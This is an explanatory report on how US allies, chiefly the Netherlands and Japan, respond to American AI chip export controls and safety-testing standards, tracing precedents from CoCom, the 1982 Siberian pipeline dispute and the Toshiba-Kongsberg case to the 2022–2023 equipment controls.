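# How US allies respond to American AI export controls and safety-testing standards

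## Why American AI controls depend on other governments

The United States limits who can obtain the technology behind advanced artificial intelligence through export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software, technology or services go to certain countries, users or uses. They mainly target China. The controls cover the most powerful AI chips, the machines that make chips and, since 2026, some AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. American agencies have also promoted their own ways of testing AI models and managing the risks, mostly through voluntary guidance and joint work with other governments' testing bodies.

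Neither export controls nor safety-testing standards can achieve much without other governments. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea carry out steps in chip production that American companies cannot soon take over, and if a rule binds only American sellers, sellers elsewhere can still fill the orders. So Washington asks allies and partners to adopt matching rules. This is called partner alignment, which is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of making AI systems follow human intent.

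### One chip, from design to data centre

The United States needs little help with the first step in making an AI chip, which is designing it. American companies account for 51% of global chip design and 68% of the design software and reusable circuit blocks that engineers use, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). The American lead is larger for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's chips much of the rest.

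A factory turns the design into silicon by printing it layer by layer with light, a process called lithography. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), can also make advanced chips, but with more steps. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks it first in the industry, with $27.5 billion in revenue. Evertiq puts the European Union's share of chipmaking equipment at 18%, against 47% for the United States and 26% for Japan, but these totals understate Europe's importance because chipmakers can't buy EUV machines anywhere else.

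A factory also needs machines that deposit thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. The other four companies in the TechInsights top five are three American ones (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American suppliers are strong here but not alone, so a customer cut off from one may find a Japanese replacement. Japan also supplies 12% of the industry's materials and South Korea 18%, according to Evertiq.

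The factory that makes a cutting-edge AI chip is most likely in Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, took 72.5% of the revenue in that business in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea took 5.9%, and China's SMIC took 5.4%. These figures also include chips for phones and other products. The Taipei Times (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that TSMC makes almost all cutting-edge AI chips.

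The processor then needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had lost 14 percentage points in a year, but Samsung had gained more, so South Korea's combined share rose from 79% to 83%.

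Most finished chips end up back in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's, including chips it makes itself, at about 10%. The estimate is based on customs records. This method works because plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new capacity at 78% in the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18% of AI chips by number but a much smaller share of computing capacity, because many of its chips are weaker models.

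That leaves somewhat under a fifth of the capacity for every other country. A host country is one whose data centres contain AI chips that customers elsewhere may use. Hosts matter less for the number of chips they hold than for the risk that someone will ship the chips onward or that a Chinese company will rent time on them from abroad. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The gap does not prove smuggling, but the US government has few ways to check without the host country's help.

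### How a licence works

An exporter first checks whether American rules apply. *Part 734* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations sets their scope, which includes everything inside the United States and American-made goods anywhere. Many of these goods need no licence. To find out whether one is needed, the exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and a technical description, and then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a requirement, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.

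The review criteria depend on the item. For example, the think tank IFP explains that before Nvidia's H200 chips can go to China, agencies must assess whether the Chinese orders would divert supply from American customers, and refuse the export if they would.

The controls differ in what sets them off. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington think tank, sorts them as follows:

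- A list-based control attaches to the item. A chip above a certain performance needs a licence because the list describes it.
- An end-user control attaches to the recipient. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people, Huawei among them, that cannot receive American goods without a licence.
- An end-use control attaches to the purpose, even if the item is on no list. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for otherwise uncontrolled goods bound for advanced chip production in China. For processors, it drew the line at the 16-nanometre generation and anything newer.

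Washington can also impose a countrywide control, which covers every buyer in a country, so that officials don't have to work out who is really behind an order. For years the United States blocked sales of its best chips to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but let commercial buyers purchase them freely. According to CSIS, the military bought the chips through shell companies.

A licence requirement can be milder than a ban or amount to one, depending on how the government reviews applications. BIS can announce that it will review them with a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant one. CSIS describes the licence requirement for controlled chips going to China as a ban in practice. Two governments can therefore apply identically worded controls to the same machine and allow very different quantities to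 be exported.

Export controls can also affect machines that customers already own, because chipmaking equipment needs maintenance, spare parts and software support for as long as it runs. A ban on new sales does not affect a machine that a Chinese factory installed three years ago, but a ban on servicing may gradually take it out of production. Controls on items cover parts and software but not the work of a visiting engineer, so the United States also controls what its citizens and companies do. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to provide any support for advanced chip production in China, even if no American goods are involved.

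American controls bind American companies first, and foreign suppliers can take the sales those companies are no longer allowed to make, which is known as backfilling. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, warned the Senate in 2023 that the planned Dutch and Japanese controls left room for backfilling because they would not restrict what Dutch and Japanese citizens did in China or single out particular Chinese companies. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that her job included making sure that "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans", according to CSIS.

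### A machine from the Netherlands

The United States can act without waiting for its allies. It claims authority under two rules over goods that foreigners make abroad. To see how the rules differ, suppose a Dutch company assembles a $100 million chipmaking machine and wants to sell it to a factory in China.

Under the de minimis rule, what counts is the American content. The company adds up the value of the American parts inside, but only the controlled ones, as BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* explains. An ordinary American screw adds nothing to the total. If the controlled parts come to $20 million, they make up 20% of the machine's value. The threshold for China is normally 25%, so the sale is outside American jurisdiction. At $30 million it is inside. (For a few countries under the heaviest restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold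 is 10%.)

A company whose product is near the threshold for American content can avoid US controls by replacing some American parts. BIS has removed this option for certain types of chipmaking equipment by setting the threshold at zero, so one controlled American chip anywhere in the machine makes it subject to the controls.

The foreign direct product rule applies to a machine based on how it was made, regardless of how much of it is American. The United States claims jurisdiction if the machine is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In December 2024, BIS extended this claim to chipmaking machines that merely contain something made in such a plant. So the Dutch company could remove every American part and put in a control chip from Taiwan, and its machine would still be covered because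 the Taiwanese factory uses American tools. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world now counts as American for this purpose.

A sale that falls under American jurisdiction does not necessarily need an American licence, and the jurisdiction itself has exceptions. For one class of lithography machine, BIS drops the zero threshold if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. A note to the regulation records that Japan did this in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. In effect, the United States offers to claim less jurisdiction over the machine if allies control it themselves.

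No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so companies can sometimes avoid an ally's controls by moving production abroad. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of several chemicals that chipmakers use. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because the control applied only to exports from Japan.

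### Tests and risk frameworks

American influence over AI safety testing has a much weaker basis. To test an AI model, evaluators give it tasks and score what it does. To find out whether it could help a hacker, they might give it software with known flaws and count how many it exploits. They might also try to write prompts that get past its safeguards. The score depends heavily on how the test is set up, including which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, and whether the developer has switched off its safeguards. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and report quite different scores.

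Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to do this work. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

A risk-management framework is broader and vaguer. It sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and reduce the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. The best-known American example, which the standards agency NIST published in 2023, has four parts. Organisations should decide who is responsible (govern), work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm (map), test and track those risks (measure), and act on the ones that matter most (manage). The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. A company that follows it carefully should know if its model is dangerous, but can still release it.

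Washington has several reasons to want its partners to use the same safety tests. American developers would rather take one test than a dozen slightly different ones. Shared methods let institutes divide up the work and compare results, which matters when a single model is on sale in a hundred countries. Common tests also give influence to whoever writes them, because the writer decides which dangers count. A partner that worries about discrimination, or about how a model behaves in Korean, may not want a test that covers only cyberattacks in English.

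The United States can impose export controls on foreign companies because so many of them depend on American parts, software and customers. A Dutch manufacturer may comply even if it thinks the American claim over its machine is outrageous. But this kind of power gives foreign companies a reason to design American technology out of their products, and it makes the wrong parties bear the losses. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the controls fall unevenly on allied economies whose companies sell heavily to China, and that cooperation will not last unless Washington offsets some of the loss. Congress has instead been considering more pressure through the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill to make allies match American equipment controls.

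Washington can't enforce a testing standard abroad the way it enforces export controls, because a British or Japanese evaluation contains no American component that would give BIS jurisdiction over it. Standards spread when institutes agree on a method, or when a large market requires a test and companies find it easier to run that test everywhere. Often they spread because officials who need a framework quickly copy an existing one. Washington's closest thing to leverage is that most of the leading developers are American, so its own institute is well placed to see new models early and partners have a reason to stay on good terms with it. But a government that borrows an American framework can keep the parts it likes and rewrite the rest without having any shipments blocked.

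## 1949 to 2021: earlier allied disputes over technology controls

American officials have asked allies to match their export controls since the start of the Cold War. For four decades they did so mainly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), where Western governments agreed on what not to sell to communist countries. Those governments settled CoCom's framework in November 1949, and it began work in January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan.

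CoCom was not based on a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, doubted that the members had ever written their agreement down. They had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and the committee could not punish them. In the early years, American aid kept them cooperating. The United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, when Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, an American law, allowed the United States to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods. Washington never used this power, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

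### How CoCom took decisions

CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Most of the arguments were about the industrial goods. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and European pressure helped bring it down to 118 by 1958.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied through its own government for a one-time exception. Delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests. A single objection was enough to block a sale, but delegates seldom objected. In 1977, they approved 836 of 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the rest were pending or withdrawn. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests.

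Governments asked for exceptions because they wanted the export orders and believed that Soviet buyers could usually find an equivalent elsewhere. The United States itself filed about two-fifths of the requests, mostly because American companies led the world in computers. Europeans thought this hypocritical, and some suspected that Washington delayed their applications to help American competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment instead found that the delays occurred because several American departments had to agree on each case.

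A government that lost an argument in CoCom could declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway. Governments did this only about a dozen times in 30 years, but they often kept awkward sales away from the committee. Washington also bypassed the committee in 1962, when it went to NATO to stop exports of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

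### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1982

Twenty years later the dispute was over a gas pipeline, and this time Washington claimed authority over the European companies themselves. The planned line would run 3,000 miles from Siberia and triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold 1982), a briefing for Congress, set out the arguments on both sides. The Reagan administration feared that NATO allies would come to depend on gas that Moscow could cut off, and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology. European governments wanted to depend less on OPEC oil and to get the equipment orders for their struggling heavy industry.

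The pipeline needed compressors, and the European companies that made them relied on a rotor patented by General Electric. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could no longer export its rotors, but a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, made them under licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies producing under American licences. The legal basis was the European licensees' promise to follow American rules when selling to third countries (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

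European governments ordered their companies to disobey the extended ban. Britain used a 1980 law on protecting trading interests to instruct four companies to honour their contracts. The European Community's foreign ministers said the ban violated international law. Dresser France's Texas parent ordered it to comply, but the French government requisitioned its services under a 1959 law. In late August a freighter left Le Havre carrying three compressors.

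Washington barred Dresser France and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Within days, the Treasury Secretary announced that penalties would cover only oil and gas equipment, and the Italian, British and West German companies that shipped next received these lighter penalties. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions, saying in his address (Reagan Library, 1982) that the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, and to strengthen controls on strategic goods. The French government promptly denied being party to any such agreement.

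ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) argues that the 1982 pipeline dispute is an imperfect precedent for chip controls because European leaders then thought their energy security was at stake, whereas limits on chipmaking equipment mainly hurt particular companies. The difference is real, though jobs also mattered a great deal in 1982. The more important problem was probably that Washington was overriding signed contracts for goods the allies had never agreed to control.

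### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

A few years later, companies in Japan and Norway broke a CoCom rule that their own governments had accepted. In 1979 a Soviet trade agency sought milling machines to cut ship propellers. It found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, and asked for the computer controllers to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company. CoCom allowed controllers that could move a tool along two axes at once, but the Soviet buyers wanted nine so that they could cut more complicated shapes.

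Both companies lied to their governments about what they were exporting. Toshiba Machine declared a two-axis model for improving Leningrad's electricity supply, and Kongsberg declared a two-axis controller. The four machines, each two storeys high, went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984. Toshiba Machine's contract was worth about $17 million. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a study from Norway's defence research institute, puts Kongsberg's share at about $2 million, while King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives $10.4 million.

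Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, most of them only one axis over the limit. According to Wicken, it did so partly because its computer division was close to bankruptcy and specialised in advanced equipment that it couldn't legally sell in the East. Another reason Wicken gives is that many European engineers thought the CoCom rules existed to protect American industry.

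A Japanese trader involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985. In a rival account, the Pentagon noticed quieter Soviet submarines and then looked for the cause. American politicians blamed the machines for making the submarines harder to track. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that no one had a reliable figure. Congress wanted to punish both companies. The administration resisted mandatory sanctions, and a government paper in the CIA's archive argued that working with Japan and Norway would do more to improve controls. In 1988 Congress nevertheless banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

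In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that Japan's trade ministry could not refuse exports on CoCom grounds, because Japanese law allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. The ministry went on refusing them, and exporters rarely objected. According to Nomos Corporation's *Japan's Strategic Trade Controls*, the government made international security a legal ground for refusal in 1987, raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, and increased the ministry's licensing staff from 40 to 103. The government also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1988 that heavy American pressure and public exposure had moved the Japanese government to act.

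The United States was in a much stronger position to press its allies than in 1982. Japan and Norway had already agreed to the two-axis limit, and their own companies had deceived them. Japan also depended heavily on the American market. Neither government had to accept that American law applied to its companies. Japan tightened its own law while still opposing American claims of jurisdiction over goods made or resold abroad.

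### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Russian veto

CoCom lost much of its purpose when the Cold War ended. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found in 1991 that support for controlling goods with both civilian and military uses was eroding. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding members in 1996, according to its own history. Russia was one of them, and the talks grew partly out of a wish to open the high-technology market to Russia, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

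Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common control lists by consensus, so any member can block a change to the lists. Each government decides for itself which sales to license, and other members cannot block its exports as CoCom delegates could.

Russia now uses this power while the West is trying to restrict Russian access to technology. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the lists, although small updates still went through. Russia is also obstructing new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

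A growing number of governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips and equipment for making EUV masks, the templates for chip patterns, to the EU's export control list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update combined Wassenaar's 2025 decisions with additional commitments by EU countries.

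The Dutch and Japanese governments have both put chipmaking equipment under national control without a Wassenaar decision, so CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) goes too far in claiming that they cannot control items that are not on the Wassenaar lists. Both still have reasons to prefer a common list, which makes it harder for China to single one of them out. The United States is meanwhile putting less effort into Wassenaar. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted its staff's travel there.

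### The EUV machine that ASML never shipped

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list in 2018, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell one to China. The Dutch government granted a licence that year for a customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials then campaigned against the sale. They first looked for a way to block it themselves under the de minimis rule, but a Commerce Department audit found that the machine's American content was below the 25% threshold.

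The United States could only try to persuade the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China. American officials held at least four rounds of talks with their Dutch counterparts. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they shared an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The export licence had expired at the end of June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The machine, which cost about $150 million, stayed in the Netherlands. ASML had still not shipped an EUV machine to China at the end of 2021.

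It is unclear how much the American pressure mattered, since the Dutch government may have shared the security concern anyway. But blocking the sale was unusually easy. The government needed no new law and never had to announce a refusal. ASML was the only maker of EUV machines, so no competitor could take the sale, and it had plenty of other buyers. It also kept selling older DUV machines to China, which still provided 27% of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS.

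### What scholars concluded about when allies join

*Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, stresses the quality of American leadership. Allies cooperated best when Washington asked for controls on goods with a clear military use and ran its own export controls credibly. They were much less willing to join what Mastanduno calls economic warfare, an effort to weaken the whole Soviet economy. If this is right, allies can be expected to adopt new controls when American officials can show a specific military danger, and to resist when the aim looks commercial or Washington makes exceptions for its own exporters. The main difficulty in testing this is deciding what counts as a clear military use, because advanced chips also have many civilian uses. A fair test has to use the evidence allies had before they decided, because labeling controls as military after allies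 accepted them would guarantee that the theory fits.

Lisa Martin, in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), compared 99 cases of economic sanctions and found that other governments cooperated more when the leading country bore significant costs itself and when an international institution supported the sanctions. Partners have more reason to believe that a leader who accepts costs won't abandon the policy and leave them exposed. The pipeline dispute fits this explanation. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers could keep selling while European manufacturers were expected to give up their contracts. Martin's argument implies that allies would be more willing to restrict sales to China after American companies have given up theirs, and less willing if Washington lets American sales resume. However, the causation could run the other way, since a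 government may accept higher costs, and win an institution's support more easily, when its allies already agree with it.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman put more weight on power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks, such as the one for bank payments, run through a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use that authority, can monitor what passes through or cut others off. For chips, this suggests that allied companies will comply, whatever their governments think, when they depend on American technology they cannot replace, and that Washington will have to bargain when they can replace it. The EUV case falls between the two. The American content was too low to trigger the existing rule, but ASML built the machine's light source in California, and Dutch officials may have expected Washington to change the rule if they refused.

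The main objection to Farrell and Newman's theory is that this kind of power can weaken with use. If so, foreign suppliers should cut their American content after each new control, and later threats should be less effective. The Soviet Union tried to do without American technology in 1982. By September, less than three months after Reagan extended the pipeline ban, it reported that a Leningrad factory had assembled its first turbine of the size the embargo had blocked.

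## October 2022 to 2023: the US acts first, then the Netherlands and Japan follow

By the autumn of 2022, the Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China for three years, but Chinese factories could still buy almost everything else they needed to make advanced chips. On 7 October, BIS stopped American companies from supplying those factories and from selling China the most powerful AI chips. It had consulted allies first, but none had committed to join, as the German research institute SWP points out. Over the next eleven months, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies were best placed to take over the lost sales, adopted controls that only partly matched the American ones.

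### The rules of 7 October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put the most powerful AI chips and computers containing them on the Commerce Control List. Exporters now needed a licence to send them to China, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS defined these chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with one another, since companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan's government said publicly that it would support enforcement, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. BIS also tightened the rules on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese companies and institutes already on the Entity List, including iFlytek, SenseTime and the National University of Defense Technology.

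Whether chipmaking equipment needed a licence depended mostly on what the buyer's factory produced. Besides the 16-nanometre limit for processors, BIS set limits of 18 nanometres for short-term memory and 128 layers for storage memory. Eleven types of machine that only advanced factories use needed a licence for any buyer in China. Most other American equipment needed one only if the factory was making chips at or beyond those limits. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14-nanometre plants could expect to be refused American equipment of any kind, while its 28-nanometre plants could keep buying general-purpose machines.

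The new licence requirement for Americans who support advanced chip production in China affected allied companies before their governments had decided anything. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said at the think tank CNAS (2022) that no American could now "go and calibrate the tool". The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, called the measures unilateral in a letter to parliament and said they hit Dutch companies indirectly, through their American staff and subsidiaries (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022).

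### Why Washington did not wait

CSIS gives two reasons why the US moved first. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so each month of negotiation would have weakened the eventual policy. The administration also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it had refused to bear, an approach Martin's study of sanctions would support. American officials also said that some allies wanted similar measures but feared Chinese retaliation, according to the NZ Herald.

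The danger of acting alone was backfilling, in which foreign companies replace the American suppliers. A senior official admitted the day before the rules came out that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time" if other countries stayed out, according to Prasashan. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stopped competing in the types of equipment that American companies dominated, because catching up would have cost billions of dollars for a small share of the market. With American companies out of China, a Japanese company might develop a replacement for the Chinese market, recover its costs there, and then compete with American companies everywhere else. The United States would then have lost revenue and created stronger rivals without holding China back for long.

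CSIS estimates that China would have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The shorter estimate looks too low for machines that would have cost Dutch or Japanese companies billions to develop. But the policy would still have been at risk of failing if those companies had taken five years.

Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf defended the US decision to act first, and its timing in particular, in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022). Elizabeth Economy, an adviser at the Commerce Department, was unsure how much say allies had. She asked whether the United States was "coordinating, or informing its allies", according to NBR's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, which adds that South Korea and others wished for more collaboration. Both views can be right, since waiting would have let China stockpile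 more equipment, but allies who had no part in designing a policy had less reason to copy it exactly.

### The agreement of January 2023

The US had been asking the Dutch for help since at least the summer. Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, had asked Schreinemacher on 1 June to stop sales of DUV machines to China. When Dassen, a member of parliament, asked whether this was true, she said the conversation was confidential, but accepted that the Americans might have economic motives for the request (Dassen and Schreinemacher 2022, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*).

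The Dutch cabinet already had its own framework for controlling chip technology, adopted in December 2020. It aimed to prevent military and other unwanted uses, avoid strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The framework let the government present new controls as Dutch policy. The aim of preserving leadership could also justify refusing American requests, because ASML funds its research partly through sales to China.

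Estevez said in late October that he expected a deal "in the near term" (WMBD Radio). President Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers separately in January, and on 27 January the White House confirmed that Japanese and Dutch officials were in Washington for talks with the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Two days later a person familiar with the talks told the Associated Press that there was an agreement (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*). No government published the agreement, and ASML said it knew no details. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal".

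People who knew the terms confirmed two of them to CSIS. Japan and the Netherlands would restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and they would stop their companies from selling China substitutes for restricted American equipment.

The governments did not disclose what Washington offered or threatened either, but some of the bargaining is visible. Secrecy was a concession, because it gave China less to retaliate against. In December 2022 the United States put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS thinks this helped to win over the Dutch and Japanese, who could now worry less about a Chinese company replacing theirs. BIS had also promised to replace its chip controls with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted them, but this meant little while Russia could veto changes at Wassenaar. As for threats,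 Washington had just claimed authority over foreign-made AI chips, and Dutch and Japanese officials could infer that it might do the same with chipmaking machines.

Japan had a further reason to cooperate, because a quarrel with Washington would have put at risk its cooperation with the United States and Europe to revive its chip industry. At a press conference on 14 February 2023, a reporter told the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, that China took 33% of Japanese equipment makers' overseas sales and that an earlier agreement with Washington had crushed Japan's chip industry. Nishimura replied that Japan had not yet decided on any new controls, according to the trade ministry (METI) transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He also described a ¥1.3 trillion programme for the industry's revival.

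### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted

Nishimura announced Japan's controls on 31 March 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They added 23 categories of equipment: eleven for depositing films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that specialises in export controls, compared them with the American list entry for deposition machines in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). It found that one Japanese category covered at least 95% of that entry and that ten others covered deposition machines not in it. The American list could be shorter in this respect because BIS's end-use control already covered everything else going to an advanced factory.

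The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the official text, covers six categories of equipment, along with related software and technology. Three are for depositing or growing films, and two concern the protective covers for EUV masks. The sixth is lithography, where the Dutch had to find a way to control immersion DUV machines that the Wassenaar list left out. Wassenaar already covered machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less, but governments calculate the feature size with a formula:

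$$\text{smallest feature} = \frac{K \times \text{wavelength of the light}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of about 1.35. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres, so the machines are not controlled. The Dutch set K at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres and makes them subject to control. Older "dry" DUV machines, with an aperture of about 0.93, still have a result of 52 nanometres under the Dutch value and remain uncontrolled.

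The Dutch then narrowed the control with a second test, which measures how accurately a machine lines up each layer with the one below. Only immersion machines accurate to within 1.5 nanometres needed a licence. This exempted some of ASML's older models, and the company did not expect the rule to change its revenue forecast for 2023, as Computable reported. The government expected companies to apply for only about 20 licences a year.

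The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | AI chips and computers containing them; 11 types of chipmaking machine; most other goods if they are for an advanced factory | 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, including immersion DUV | Six categories of chipmaking equipment, including newer immersion DUV |
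| Destination | China | All countries, with simpler licences for 42 countries and regions | All countries outside the EU |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories; case by case for American and many allied owners | Case by case for China; approval if officials see no risk of military use | Case by case |
| Named companies | 28 under stricter rules | None | None |
| Servicing | Licence for parts, repairs and any support by Americans at advanced factories | No matching restriction on Japanese citizens | Licence for specially designed parts, software and technology; no matching restriction on Dutch citizens |

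The rules matched best on the most advanced machines and much less well on the factories that used them. A Japanese company could generally still sell an unlisted machine to SMIC's 14-nanometre plant, while an American company could not. Dutch officials did have some control over servicing. Schreinemacher told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)* (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023) that ASML's machines always need Dutch employees to set them up and get them working, and that this requires export licences.

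Soon after the January talks, CSIS tried to predict the rules and was only partly right. It correctly expected the controls to start at immersion DUV, although the Dutch controlled only the newer models. It also expected the Dutch to rely on an EU provision about weapons of mass destruction, but they used a broader one that lets member states control goods for public security. CSIS thought both allies would treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories differently. Neither published rule makes that distinction, though officials may still make it when they decide on licences. The Dutch government could also adopt a presumption of denial without disclosing it, so the published texts alone don't show how closely the allies followed Washington.

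### Why neither ally named China

A Dutch member of parliament, Derk Jan Eppink, asked Schreinemacher why her announcement had not mentioned China. She answered that Dutch export policy is country-neutral, and that the risk differs between transactions even when the goods go to the same country. According to METI, Nishimura said on 31 March that Japan's measure was "not intended to keep step with" the American one, and that he had no particular country in mind.

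Few people took this literally. Jiji Press' headline, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), described the ministry as having exports to China in mind. The design supports that reading. Exporters needed individual licences for about 160 countries and regions, including China, but most of these have no factory that could use the machines. Exporters could use a simplified procedure for 42 others, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

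The neutral wording still made retaliation harder to justify, and both countries had a lot to lose. Dutch trade with China was worth €73 billion in 2021, and China took around 30% of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment. The wording also put the allies in a better legal position, because trade law forbids governments to discriminate between trading partners unless an exception applies. *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reports that China's commerce ministry called Japan's controls a departure from international trade rules. Nishimura had already said on 4 April that the controls were consistent with those rules and did not amount to a ban, according to METI. A rule for all destinations also lets officials examine sales to third countries from which the machines might be sent on to China.

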